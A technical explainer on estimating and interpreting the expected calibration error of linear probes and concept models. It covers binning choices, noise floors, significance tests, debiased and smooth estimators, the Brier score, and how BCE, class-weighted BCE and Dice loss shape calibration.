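Anyone reporting a probe's calibration error therefore has to say which version they used. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* gives 0.05 as the conventional limit for good calibration. The probe in the example meets that limit on the top-label version but not on the binary one. To read s as a probability, one needs the binary version. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes it as the usual choice for two classes, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses it, with ten bins, to evaluate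 language models' forecasts of yes/no events.

### Choosing the bins

Equal-width bins split the range of scores evenly and are easy to compare across probes. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, describe 15 such bins as the most popular choice. But scores tend to cluster, so some bins may contain only a handful of cases. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, observe that one or two bins usually determine most of the ECE, because networks give most of their predictions a confidence close to 1.

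Equal-count binning avoids this by sorting the cases by score and splitting them into groups of the same size, so each observed frequency is computed from the same number of cases. Roelofs and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true calibration error, and found that equal-count bins estimated it more accurately than equal-width bins.

For a rare concept, however, equal-count bins can group together the scores that matter most. Suppose 95% of pixels have an arm score below 0.05. Nine of ten equal-count bins then lie entirely below 0.05, and the tenth contains every pixel that scores 0.05 or more. Scores of 0.3 and 0.9 share this bin, so their errors can cancel. Ten equal-width bins would separate them, but the lowest bin would hold at least 95% of the pixels and dominate the ECE. It is therefore best to compute the ECE with equal-count bins and draw the reliability diagram with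 equal-width bins, which show the high scores in detail.

The number of bins matters because overestimates and underestimates cancel within a bin. For example, a model might score ten cases at 0.62, of which eight are positive, and ten cases at 0.78, of which six are positive. In a single bin from 0.6 to 0.8, the mean score and the observed frequency are both 0.70, so the gap is 0. Splitting that bin at 0.7 gives two bins, each with a gap of 0.18.

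Splitting a bin never lowers the ECE, and raises it whenever the two parts have errors in opposite directions. In the 100-case example, all errors go in the same direction, so merging all the bins into one would leave the ECE at 0.095 (a mean score of 0.345 minus a base rate of 0.25), but would reduce the MCE from 0.20 to 0.095.

With too many bins, each observed frequency depends on only a few cases, so it varies by chance. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size and also depends on how the scores are distributed and on the true calibration curve. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead uses a simple formula: for N cases, the number of bins is log₂ N + 1, rounded up, with a minimum of five. This gives 11 bins for 1,000 cases and eight for 100.

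Repeating the computation with different numbers of bins shows whether the result depends on that choice. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured the calibration of language models on multiple-choice questions in many languages, using 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 bins. From ten bins upwards, the ECE of LLaMA-3 on the non-English questions stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%. It was substantially higher than the ECE for English at every number of bins, so the number of bins can't explain the difference.

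### Several concepts

The ECE for five concept models can be computed separately for each model and averaged, or computed once from the pooled scores. Pooling can cancel out opposite errors. Suppose an arm model and an eye model each give a score of 0.8 to the same number of pixels. If 60% of the arm model's pixels show an arm and all of the eye model's pixels show an eye, the combined frequency is 80%. The pooled gap is then 0, although each model is off by 0.2.

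Nixon and colleagues found a large effect of this kind on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They corrected a network's confidence by replacing it with the accuracy observed in each bin, pooled over all classes. The ordinary ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but the error computed separately for each class fell only from 0.224 to 0.181.

A logical rule uses the arm score and the eye score as separate inputs, so each concept needs its own ECE. An average over concepts is a convenient summary, but it should come with the individual values, since one badly calibrated concept can make a rule unreliable. An average that weights concepts by their number of positive cases mostly reflects the common ones.

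The same reasoning applies to data from different places. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, which uses tissue images from several medical centres, computes the ECE for each held-out part of the data and then averages the results. If the base rates of the parts differ, pooling the parts can let scores that are too high in one cancel scores that are too low in another.

### Scores for every pixel

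For a concept model that scores pixels, each pixel counts as one case, and its label is positive if it lies inside the concept's mask. If the bin boundaries are fixed, a program only needs three running totals per bin (the number of pixels, the sum of their scores and the number of positive pixels). It can update these image by image without storing all the scores.

The definition P(y = 1 | s) = s refers to the whole population of pixels, so each concept needs one ECE computed over the pixels of all images. An average of per-image ECEs would measure something different. For example, suppose two images each have 100 pixels scored 0.5, and all of these pixels show an arm in one image and none do in the other. Half of the 200 pixels show an arm, so the scores are calibrated over both images, even though each image on its own has a gap of 0.5. Pooling the pixels gives large images more weight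 than small ones, unless one resizes all images to the same size or gives each the same total weight.

The number of pixels greatly overstates the amount of evidence, because Schwalbe and colleagues enlarge each concept model's output to the size of the mask before comparing the two. Enlarging a 25 by 25 grid to 400 by 400 pixels, for example, turns 625 scores into 160,000, nearly all of them interpolated from neighbouring scores. A report should therefore give the number of images as well as the number of pixels.

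Background pixels can also make the ECE misleadingly small, because they are numerous and easy to score. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) describes the same problem for classifiers that choose each document's labels from a very large set, almost none of which apply. One classifier's ECE was 0.05% over all labels but 9.25% over the five highest-scoring labels of each document.

### What a report must state

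You can't tell how a measure was computed from its name alone. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists three names for the unweighted average over classes: class-wise ECE, macro subset ECE and static calibration error. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) also found that a widely used program for the static calibration error pools the classes, although Nixon and colleagues had defined the measure as an average over classes.

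Anyone reporting the error therefore has to state whether it is binary or top-label, and whether it is computed separately for each concept or pooled over concepts. They should also give the number of bins, whether the bins have equal width or equal counts, and whether the gaps are absolute or squared. Roelofs and colleagues average the squared gaps and take the square root, which gives large gaps more influence and would change the 0.095 in the example to 0.116.

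Schwalbe and colleagues average the ECE and the MCE over their five concepts and name the test data, but they don't list the number of bins among their settings. They also give no formula for the ECE, though their definition of calibration suggests the top-label version. A reader who wants to compare another concept model with theirs has to guess the number of bins and the version of the ECE.

The sample size and the base rate are just as necessary. Schwalbe and colleagues tested each concept model only on images that contain the concept, but evaluated their logical rules on all test images. Arm pixels, for example, are rarer in the full test set, so a model calibrated on images with arms may give scores that are too high on the full set.

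Finally, the report must state which data were used for the measurement and whether the same data were used to fit the probe, choose a layer or learn a correction. A complete statement for the example could read: "The binary ECE is 0.095 and the MCE is 0.20, computed from absolute gaps for one concept, with four equal-width bins and 100 test cases, 25% of them positive. None of these cases were used for fitting or selection. Scores are too high in every bin."

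## Judging an expected calibration error

The ECE of 0.095 in the 100-case example is hard to interpret on its own. Chance accounts for part of it, because even a perfectly calibrated probe gets an ECE above zero on a finite test set. A much lower ECE would not prove good calibration, since the ECE can be low despite large errors if they affect few cases or cancel each other out.

### The noise floor

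Suppose that exactly half of all cases with a score of 0.5 are positive. A sample of ten such cases contains exactly five positives only about a quarter of the time, and any other result produces a gap. In a bin of n cases with true frequency p, the average gap due to chance is about

sqrt(2p(1 − p) / (πn))

This is the standard deviation of the observed frequency, sqrt(p(1 − p)/n), multiplied by about 0.8 to convert it into an average distance. For p = 0.5, the formula gives 0.13 with ten cases and 0.013 with 1,000.

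The ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so chance gaps in different bins add up. Their weighted average is the noise floor, the ECE that a perfectly calibrated probe gets on average. If the scores spread evenly over ten equally filled bins, the formula gives these values:

| Test cases | Average ECE of a perfect probe | ECE that one perfect probe in 20 exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
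| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.014 |

With ten bins, the floor is roughly 1/√N for N cases. Doubling the number of bins raises it by about 40%. The floor is lower when scores are near 0 or 1, because frequencies there vary less. If a probe's scores are all 0.02 or 0.98, the floor for 1,000 cases in ten equal bins is about 0.011 instead of 0.03. It is therefore best to compute the floor from the probe's own scores, using each bin's mean score as p. For the 100-case example, this gives 0.048, about half of the measured 0.095.

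Roelofs and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a simulated classifier that was perfectly calibrated and had the score distribution of a real image classifier. They drew a million samples of 200 cases each and computed the ECE of each sample with 15 equal-width bins. The ECE consistently indicated substantial miscalibration. They also found that the overestimate is largest when the true error is smallest. This makes corrections harder to compare, because the better a correction works, the larger the share of its remaining ECE that is noise.

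### The 0.05 rule

Some researchers treat an ECE below 0.05 as good calibration, as in the medical probe study. The table shows why this threshold can't work for every test set. With evenly spread scores, a perfectly calibrated probe would almost always fail with 100 cases and would pass about half the time with 400. With 10,000 cases, noise is small enough that an ECE of 0.05 means the scores are off by about five percentage points on average.

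Whether five points is acceptable depends on the base rate. If 1% of pixels show an arm, a probe that gives every pixel a score of 0.05 overstates the frequency fivefold, but its ECE is only 0.04. A probe that gives every pixel 0 has an even lower ECE of 0.01. The top-label version has the same weakness. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when accuracy is high, a model can get a deceptively low ECE by assigning high confidence to everything.

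The acceptable calibration error also depends on how the scores are used, since a logical rule that combines several concept models can add up their errors. The 0.05 rule is at most a rough guide for large test sets in which neither answer is rare. A better limit is based on how large an error is acceptable in the application.

### Testing whether chance explains the error

*Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) points out that the ECE measures the size of an error but doesn't show whether chance could have produced it. A simulation can test this by keeping the probe's scores and drawing a new label for each case at random, with the score as the probability of a positive, so that the scores are perfectly calibrated by construction. Repeating this 1,000 times and computing the ECE each time shows how often the simulated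 ECE is at least as large as the measured one. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the runs, chance is an unlikely explanation.

In the 100-case example, the simulated values would average about 0.048 with a standard deviation of about 0.019, so a perfectly calibrated probe would seldom reach 0.095. The direction of the errors is stronger evidence of miscalibration. The scores add up to 34.5, so if the probe were calibrated, about 34.5 cases should be positive, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Only 25 were positive, about three standard deviations fewer.

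A test can also miss real miscalibration. Roelofs and colleagues ran simulations with evenly spread scores and a false-alarm rate of 5%, measuring the error as the root mean squared gap. Detecting an error of 2% reliably took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. A probe may therefore be miscalibrated even if a small study finds no significant miscalibration. With a very large test set, even an error of 0.2% can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

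*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes a new measure of miscalibration, with two tests of perfect calibration. One test controls the false-alarm rate at any sample size, and the other does so only for large samples.

### Confidence intervals for related cases

The simulation and the noise floor both assume that the cases are independent. Pixels from one photograph are not independent, and neither are 20 paraphrases of one fact, since a probe that gets one wrong will probably get most of the others wrong too. Suppose a test set has 1,000 statements, 20 for each of 50 facts, and errors on the same fact have a correlation of 0.5. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the number of cases by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5, or 10.5, so the 1,000 statements carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. This raises the noise floor from 0.03 to about 0.10.

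With the bootstrap, one can measure the uncertainty without knowing the correlation. It draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all. Repeating this many times gives a range of ECE values. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), Kumar, Liang and Ma used 1,000 such draws to compute 90% intervals. When cases are related, one should draw whole images or whole facts, each with all its pixels or paraphrases, because drawing individual pixels would make the interval far too narrow.

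The bootstrap shows how much the ECE varies, but it doesn't remove the overestimate. Each draw adds new noise to the noise already in the test set, so the bootstrap values tend to lie above the measured ECE. Even for a perfectly calibrated probe, the bootstrap interval will normally exclude zero, so it can't replace the test. The interval is also unreliable when there are only a few images or facts to draw from.

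### Estimators that correct for noise

Subtracting the noise floor from an ECE doesn't correct it properly, because real gaps and noise don't simply add up. In a bin where the true gap is 0.10 and the observed frequency has a standard deviation of 0.15, noise alone would give an average gap of 0.12. Noise and the real gap together give an average of 0.145 rather than the sum, 0.22, because chance sometimes makes the real gap look smaller.

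Squared gaps do add up. In the same bin, the expected squared gap is 0.10² + 0.15². The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, therefore subtracts an estimate of the noise from each squared gap:

Σ (nₘ / N) · [(oₘ − sₘ)² − oₘ(1 − oₘ) / (nₘ − 1)]

The symbols are the same as in the ECE formula. In the 100-case example, the correction reduces the root mean squared gap from 0.116 to 0.086. Kumar and colleagues prove that with B bins, the number of cases needed for an accurate estimate grows with √B if the correction is used, and with B if it isn't.

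This proof covers only squared gaps. Kumar and colleagues also propose a correction for the ordinary ECE, but they call it a heuristic. The debiased estimate can be negative when a probe is well calibrated. It also does not replace a calibration test. *T-Cal* (2022) found no clear relation between debiased values and test results on several corrected image classifiers.

Roelofs and colleagues propose another estimator, which chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as the observed frequency keeps rising from bin to bin. In ten comparisons of correction methods, this estimator identified the best method seven times, while the usual ECE did so three times. Their estimator assumes that a higher score means a higher frequency, which would be false for an arm model that gives its highest scores to puppets. The debiased estimator was more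 accurate for nearly perfect classifiers.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error without bins. It divides the test set into five parts and uses four of them to learn a correction, which indicates whether scores of a given size are too low or too high. On the fifth part, it takes y − s for each case whose score the correction would raise and s − y for each case whose score it would lower, then averages these values. If a probe is perfectly calibrated, the direction of the correction is arbitrary and the expected average is zero. If the correction goes the wrong way for some scores, those cases reduce the estimate, so its expected value never exceeds the true error.

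To compare 17 estimators, Berta and colleagues took the scores of 176 yes/no classifiers for tabular data and drew new labels from known probabilities, so they knew the true error. Most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same cases overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE. But the ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate as the standard V-ECE. Equal-count bins therefore seem good enough for a yes/no probe with a thousand or more independent test cases, although the classifiers in this comparison were not probes and most had small true errors. Berta and colleagues also prove that no estimator can be unbiased, even in the simplest setting.

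### Rare concepts

None of these estimators solves the imbalance problem, because the ECE weights each bin by its number of cases. Suppose that 99% of pixels are background with perfectly calibrated scores, and the remaining 1% all score 0.9, although only 30% of them show an arm. The ECE is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, and the MCE is 0.6. The pixels in this 1% would trigger a logical rule's alarm, although 70% of them show no arm. Schwalbe and colleagues measured a similar combination of low ECE and high MCE in concept models trained with the Dice loss.

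ECE can also hide errors on unusual inputs. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) warns that measures over a whole test set mostly reflect typical cases and are insensitive to outliers. A truth probe could have a low ECE on a large set of mostly simple statements and still be badly wrong about the few unusual ones.

The MCE reveals the problem in the pixel example, but it is very noisy. With 100 cases in ten equal bins and evenly spread scores, even a perfectly calibrated probe has a gap above 0.2 in at least one bin about 70% of the time. It is better to compute the ECE only over the scores that matter, for example those above 0.5. In the pixel example, this gives 0.6.

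The restriction has to use the scores, not the labels. If one kept only the pixels that show an arm, the observed frequency would be 1 in every bin, and a perfectly calibrated score of 0.7 would appear to be 0.3 too low. One should also choose the range before looking at the results, since the worst range in any test set looks bad partly by chance. The restricted ECE has a higher noise floor because it uses fewer cases. If only 1% of 10,000 independent cases score above 0.5, an ECE restricted to those scores uses only 100 cases.

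### Errors that cancel

Too many bins raise the ECE through noise, and too few lower it because errors within a bin cancel. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for any fixed set of bins, a classifier with continuous scores can have a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. This happens if its scores are far too low for half the cases in each bin and far too high for the other half. This pattern is unlikely in a linear probe, where the frequency usually changes gradually with the score, but milder cancellation does occur. When they measured the top-label calibration of an ImageNet classifier on 25,000 images, the error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large.

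Finer bins can't reveal errors that cancel between groups of cases with the same score, as with the pooled arm and eye models. Suppose a truth probe gives a score of 0.7 to 500 affirmative and 500 negated statements. If 90% of the affirmative statements and 50% of the negated ones are true, the combined frequency is 70% and the gap is zero, although the score is off by 0.2 for each group.

The solution is to compute the ECE for each group separately, but this only works for groups that someone has thought to label. Splitting the data also makes each estimate noisier. If 1,000 cases fall into ten equal groups, each has only 100 cases, and the noise floor rises from 0.03 to 0.10. With enough groups, some will look miscalibrated by chance. Testing 20 groups of a perfectly calibrated probe at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average.

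### Smooth ECE and distance from calibration

Another flaw of the ECE is that a tiny change in the scores can change it greatly, as *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) points out. Suppose that half of all statements are true and a probe gives every statement a score of 0.5. Its ECE is zero. If it gives the true statements 0.51 and the false ones 0.49, the exact ECE rises to 0.49, because every statement scored 0.51 is true and every statement scored 0.49 is false. The binned ECE depends on the number of bins. With fewer than 50 equal-width bins, an odd number puts both scores in the middle bin and gives an ECE of zero, while an even number separates them and gives 0.49.

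They propose measuring the distance from calibration instead, which is how far the scores would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. In this example, moving every score to 0.5, a change of 0.01, is enough, so the distance is at most 0.01. A small distance means only that a calibrated set of scores is close by, not that each score matches the frequency of positives. The probe's 0.51 is still a very poor estimate for statements that are always true.

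Computing the exact distance requires information about the inputs, but most calibration measures use only scores and labels. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) therefore introduces a practical approximation. At each point between 0 and 1, the method averages the differences y − s over all cases, using a bell curve of width σ to give more weight to cases with nearby scores. It then averages the absolute values of these averages over the range, with more weight where scores are common. A wider curve gives a lower final value, and the method picks the width at which that value equals σ. This removes the need to choose the number of bins and their boundaries.

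Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the smooth ECE of a population lies between half the distance from calibration and twice the square root of that distance. They use a version of the distance that depends only on scores and labels. The bounds are loose, so a smooth ECE of 0.05 is compatible with any distance from about 0.0006 to 0.10. Smoothing doesn't remove sampling noise, so their software draws bootstrap bands around the curve. For a probe that gives only a few distinct scores, they consider it reasonable to put each score in its own bin.

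The smoothing width matters too, so a report should state whether it was fixed or chosen automatically. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, draws its smoothed reliability diagrams with a fixed width of 0.05 instead of the automatic one. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, an older smoothing method had the least bias for perfectly calibrated classifiers but by far the most for realistic ones.

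Those who prefer ordinary bins can shift all the bin boundaries by the same random amount and add the average bin width to the ECE, as Błasiok and colleagues suggest. This gives an upper bound on the distance from calibration, but with ten bins the bound can't fall below about 0.10.

### Whether the scores are useful

A probe that predicts the base rate for every case has a perfect ECE, but *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) calls such a system "mostly useless". *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that the smooth ECE does not penalize such a probe either.

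Subramani and colleagues compared two methods of estimating whether a language model's calls to external software were correct. One recalibrated the model's own confidence, and the other also used signals from the model's inner layers. On 750 test cases with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the methods had nearly equal smooth ECEs of 0.041 and 0.040. To compare their usefulness, the researchers awarded one point for carrying out a correct call and subtracted a penalty for carrying out an incorrect one. Averaged over a wide range of penalties, the first method scored 0.110 points per call and the second 0.144. The second was better at telling correct calls from incorrect ones, which ECE does not measure.

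The Brier score captures both qualities in one number. It is the average of (s − y)², so lower values are better. If all the scores in a bin are equal, it has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

The uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and it is the same for every probe on a given test set. The miscalibration is the average squared gap. The resolution is the average squared distance between the bins' observed frequencies and the base rate, so it rewards a probe for separating likely cases from unlikely ones. In the 100-case example, with a base rate of 0.25, the uncertainty is 0.188:

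| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe in the example | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.106 |
| Same probe with perfectly corrected scores | 0 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Score of 0.25 for every case | 0 | 0 | 0.188 |

The miscalibrated probe is far better than the calibrated constant. Correcting its scores would improve it further, but only slightly.

For a rare concept, every Brier score is small, so one has to compare it with the score from predicting the base rate for every example. In the pixel example, suppose the probe gives background pixels a probability of 0.001 and one in 1,000 of them shows an arm. The probe's Brier score is then 0.0067, which is worse than the 0.0040 from giving every pixel the base rate of 0.004. One can't tell this from the ECE of 0.006.

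A Brier score alone doesn't show whether a probe is calibrated, because good resolution can make up for large gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Splitting the score into miscalibration and resolution does show it, but the split uses bins, so noise inflates both terms. The log loss splits similarly and penalises confident errors more heavily. If a probe gives a pixel a 0.001 probability of showing an arm and the pixel does show one, it adds 6.9 to the total log loss but only 1 to the total squared error. This makes the log loss better at exposing false certainty, but a few wrong labels can dominate it.

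### A checklist for reading a reported ECE

1. Find out whether the ECE is binary or top-label, how many bins it uses and whether it pools several concepts. Without this information, don't compare it with other values.
2. Check that the test data played no part in fitting or selecting the probe, and that their base rate matches the intended use.
3. Count the independent units, such as images or facts, and estimate the noise floor. For ten equally filled bins and evenly spread scores, it is about one divided by the square root of that number.
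4. If the ECE is close to the floor, conclude only that the test found no miscalibration. With fewer than 500 independent cases, it could have missed an error of 0.10.
5. If the ECE is well above the floor, look for a test or a bootstrap interval based on whole units. Use the reliability diagram to see whether the scores are too high or too low.
6. Compare the ECE with the base rate. If the concept is rare, ask for the gap among the scores that will trigger a decision, and for the number of cases behind it.
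7. Look for separate results for each concept and for any group where the probe might behave differently.
8. Compare the probe's Brier score or log loss with that of a constant base-rate prediction. If the probe doesn't beat the constant, its scores are no use as probabilities in their present form, however low the ECE.
9. Decide how large an error the application can tolerate, and judge the ECE against that limit instead of 0.05.

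## How the training loss affects calibration

Whether a probe's scores match frequencies depends first on the training loss. Binary cross-entropy (BCE), the log loss averaged over all cases, is lowest when every score equals the true probability. Class-balanced BCE and Dice loss, which are popular for rare concepts, are lowest at other scores. But even BCE can produce a badly overconfident probe if the probe has too many weights for the amount of training data.

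### The scores that minimise BCE

Take a group of cases with identical activations, a share p of them positive. The probe gives them all the same score s, so their average BCE is

L(s) = −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s)

and its slope is

dL/ds = −p/s + (1 − p)/(1 − s) = (s − p) / (s(1 − s))

The denominator is always positive, so the slope is negative when s is below p and positive when s is above it. The loss is therefore lowest at s = p. If 70% of the cases are positive, the loss is 0.69 at a score of 0.5, 0.61 at 0.7 and 0.76 at 0.9.

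A loss is a proper scoring rule if its average is lowest when the score s equals the true probability p. The Brier score is proper because the slope of its average is 2(s − p), which is zero at s = p. The absolute difference between score and label isn't proper. Its average, p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s, is a straight line in s, so with p = 0.7 it is lowest at s = 1 instead of s = 0.7.

A probe can't set its scores one by one, because it has only its weights and its offset b to adjust. For a single case, the slope of the BCE with respect to the logit is s − y. Raising b raises all logits equally, so b has its best value when s − y averages zero over the training set. In other words:

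mean score = share of positive cases

In the earlier 100-case example, the scores averaged 0.345, but only 25% of the cases were positive. Fitting an offset b with BCE on those cases would have lowered the average score to 0.25. The average score no longer equals the fraction of positives if training also penalises large values of b, which is a good reason to penalise only the other weights.

A correct average still leaves room for errors in individual scores. BCE gives the right score everywhere only under three conditions:

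- The training set has to be large enough for its frequencies to be close to the true ones.
- The probe must have a suitable form. For a linear probe, this means that the true logit, log(p/(1 − p)), is a weighted sum of the activations plus an offset. Random labelling errors are enough to violate this. If 5% of the labels in each class are wrong, the frequency of positive labels never leaves the range from 5% to 95%, while the sigmoid goes all the way to 0 and 1.
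- No linear boundary may separate the positive training cases perfectly from the negative ones. With such a boundary, BCE has no minimum at all.

### Weighting the rarer class

Class-balanced BCE multiplies the loss of every positive case by a number w (a single class weight, not the probe's list of weights). The average loss for the group above becomes −wp log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s). Setting its slope to zero gives s/(1 − s) = wp/(1 − p), and therefore

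s = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If 2% of pixels show an arm, there are 49 background pixels for each arm pixel, and w = 49 gives both classes the same total weight. The best score for a pixel with a 2% chance of showing an arm is then 0.98/(0.98 + 0.98) = 0.5. Other probabilities change as follows:

| True probability | Best score with w = 49 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.047 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 |

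The weighting preserves the order of the scores, so the AUROC doesn't reveal it. On the logit scale, it adds the same amount everywhere:

logit of s = log(p / (1 − p)) + log w

Subtracting log w from every logit therefore undoes the weighting. With w = 49, log w is 3.89. A score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.20, which becomes −1.69 after the subtraction, so the corrected score is 0.16. The same correction works if someone balances the classes by keeping only one in 49 negative cases.

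The subtraction is exact only if the weighted probe's scores match the formula. If the true logit isn't linear in the activations, weighting also changes which errors the probe makes, and subtracting a constant can't undo that. The corrected scores are still worth checking on held-out data with the original class frequencies.

People weight the classes because an unweighted probe for a rare concept may never give a score as high as 0.5, and so predict "no" for every pixel. Lowering the threshold solves this without distorting the scores. A weighted score is above 0.5 when the true probability is above 1/(1 + w), so an unweighted probe with a threshold of 0.02 makes the same decisions as a weighted one with w = 49 and a threshold of 0.5, provided both have reached their optimum.

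### Dice loss

The Dice coefficient measures how well two masks agree. It is twice the area of their overlap divided by the sum of their areas. Dice loss applies this to scores:

Dice loss = 1 − 2 Σ sᵢyᵢ / (Σ sᵢ + Σ yᵢ)

The sums run over all pixels. This is the version with a linear denominator, and the following result holds only for it. Nordström, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Image Segmentation With Soft-Dice*, derived the best scores when the labels are uncertain. They replace each label by the probability pᵢ that pixel i belongs to the mask, which turns the fraction into

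D = 2 Σ sᵢpᵢ / (Σ sᵢ + Σ pᵢ)

The slope of D with respect to a single score is

(2pᵢ − D) / (Σ sⱼ + Σ pⱼ)

If pᵢ is above D/2, raising the score improves D, and it goes on doing so until the score reaches 1. If pᵢ is below D/2, lowering the score to 0 is best. Writing D* for the highest D that any set of scores can achieve, the optimum is

s = 1 if p > D*/2, and s = 0 if p < D*/2

Only pixels exactly at the threshold can have a score in between. Since D* is at most 1, the threshold is never above 0.5.

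Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels in three groups:

| Pixels | True probability | Best score under BCE | Best score under Dice loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 800 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

Giving a score of 1 to the first group alone yields D = 0.73. Adding the second group raises D to 0.75, and adding the third lowers it to 0.25. The threshold is therefore about 0.38, so pixels with a 40% chance of belonging to the mask get a score of 1. The result is more extreme when the activations carry no information. If every pixel has a 10% chance of showing an arm, training with BCE gives them all a score of 0.1, while training with Dice loss gives them all a score of 1.

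This also means that the average score is a poor measure of how common the concept is. Nordström and colleagues prove that if the average probability is v, the average score at the optimum can be anywhere from v² to 1. For a concept that covers 10% of the pixels, the average score can therefore be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

Replacing labels with probabilities gives the true expected Dice coefficient if the total area of the mask is certain, and a close approximation if the area varies little.

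A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a probe can only approach this optimum as its logits grow. How extreme its scores become depends on when training stops and how strongly it penalises large weights.

Lux, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond scalar losses*, explain the same effect through the training steps. They consider a set of pixels that the network can't tell apart, some inside the mask and some outside, which all get the same score s. Under BCE, each pixel inside pushes the shared logit up by 1 − s and each pixel outside pushes it down by s. These updates cancel when s equals the share of pixels inside. Under Dice loss, the updates in both directions contain the factor s(1 − s), which is zero only when s is 0 or 1, so the final score need not equal that share.

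Because of the same factor, Dice loss barely corrects confident mistakes. If a pixel inside the mask has a score of 0.001, the BCE gradient at its logit has a magnitude of 0.999, almost the maximum. Dice loss multiplies its gradient by 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a pixel scored 0.5. This fits the high maximum calibration error that Schwalbe and colleagues measured in concept models trained with Dice loss.

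Another common version of the loss squares the scores in the denominator, which changes the optimum. Setting the slope to zero gives s = p/D*, or 1 if that ratio exceeds 1. Pixels that all have a 10% chance of showing an arm then get a score of 0.32. These scores are still too high, but they aren't all 0 or 1. Anyone reporting "Dice loss" therefore needs to say which version.

### Why researchers use Dice loss anyway

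Dice loss is most popular in medical imaging, where a tumour may fill a tiny part of the image. BCE counts an improvement on a background pixel as much as one on a tumour pixel, but Nordström and colleagues note that clinicians care more about the tumour and its surroundings. Researchers also usually judge masks by their Dice coefficient. Nordström and colleagues prove that scores approaching the optimum of Dice loss give the best possible Dice coefficient when thresholded at any value between 0 and 1. Someone who needs only a mask therefore has a good reason to train with Dice loss.

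Lux and colleagues add that Dice loss avoids poor local minima, which often trap networks trained pixel by pixel on very imbalanced data. This reason for using Dice loss doesn't apply to a linear concept model, because its BCE is convex in the weights, so every minimum is global.

The practical advantage is also less clear than the popularity of the loss suggests. Lux and colleagues trained whole segmentation networks to find masses in breast X-rays and averaged the five best of 25 runs for each loss:

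| Training | ECE | MCE | Dice coefficient of the masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.0038 | 0.19 | 66.2% |
| Dice loss | 0.0058 | 0.32 | 64.9% |
| Cross-entropy plus Dice loss | 0.0049 | 0.31 | 71.8% |
| Dice loss with modified training steps | 0.0026 | 0.15 | 74.3% |

Here, training with Dice loss alone gave no better masks than cross-entropy (both scores vary by more than three points between runs), but training with the sum of the two losses did. The ECE is tiny in every row, as is usual for rare concepts, so the MCE shows the damage to calibration more clearly.

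Lux and colleagues propose the correction in the last row. It replaces the factor s(1 − s) with the size of the error, |y − s|, and keeps the rest of the Dice step. At a given Dice coefficient D, this amounts to BCE with a weight of 2/D − 1 on the pixels inside the mask. With D = 0.74 the weight is 1.7, so a true probability of 0.3 still becomes a score of 0.42. However, the scores cross 0.5 exactly where the true probability is D/2, which is the threshold for the best mask.

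A simpler way to get both good scores and good masks from a concept model is to train it with BCE and then threshold its scores. *Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation* (2023) notes that thresholding the BCE optimum at the right value gives an optimum of Dice loss. That value isn't known in advance, but one can try several on held-out images and keep the one with the highest Dice coefficient. A logical rule can still use the original scores. How well this works for a real probe depends on how close the probe comes to the BCE optimum.

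### How BCE leads to overconfidence

When a probe has more weights than training examples, as with Marks and Tegmark's set of 354 statements, a linear boundary can usually separate the examples perfectly. Suppose the probe has found such a boundary, and every example has a logit of at least 1 on the correct side. Its BCE is then at most 0.31. Doubling all weights and the offset lowers that limit to 0.13, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to 0.00005. Scaling them up further always reduces the loss, so the loss has no minimum and the weights grow as long as training continues.

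This growth doesn't change any prediction, because every logit keeps its sign. A probe that is right on 90% of new cases stays right on 90%, but its scores move towards 0 and 1. Its ECE approaches its error rate of 10%, and its log loss on the new cases rises without limit.

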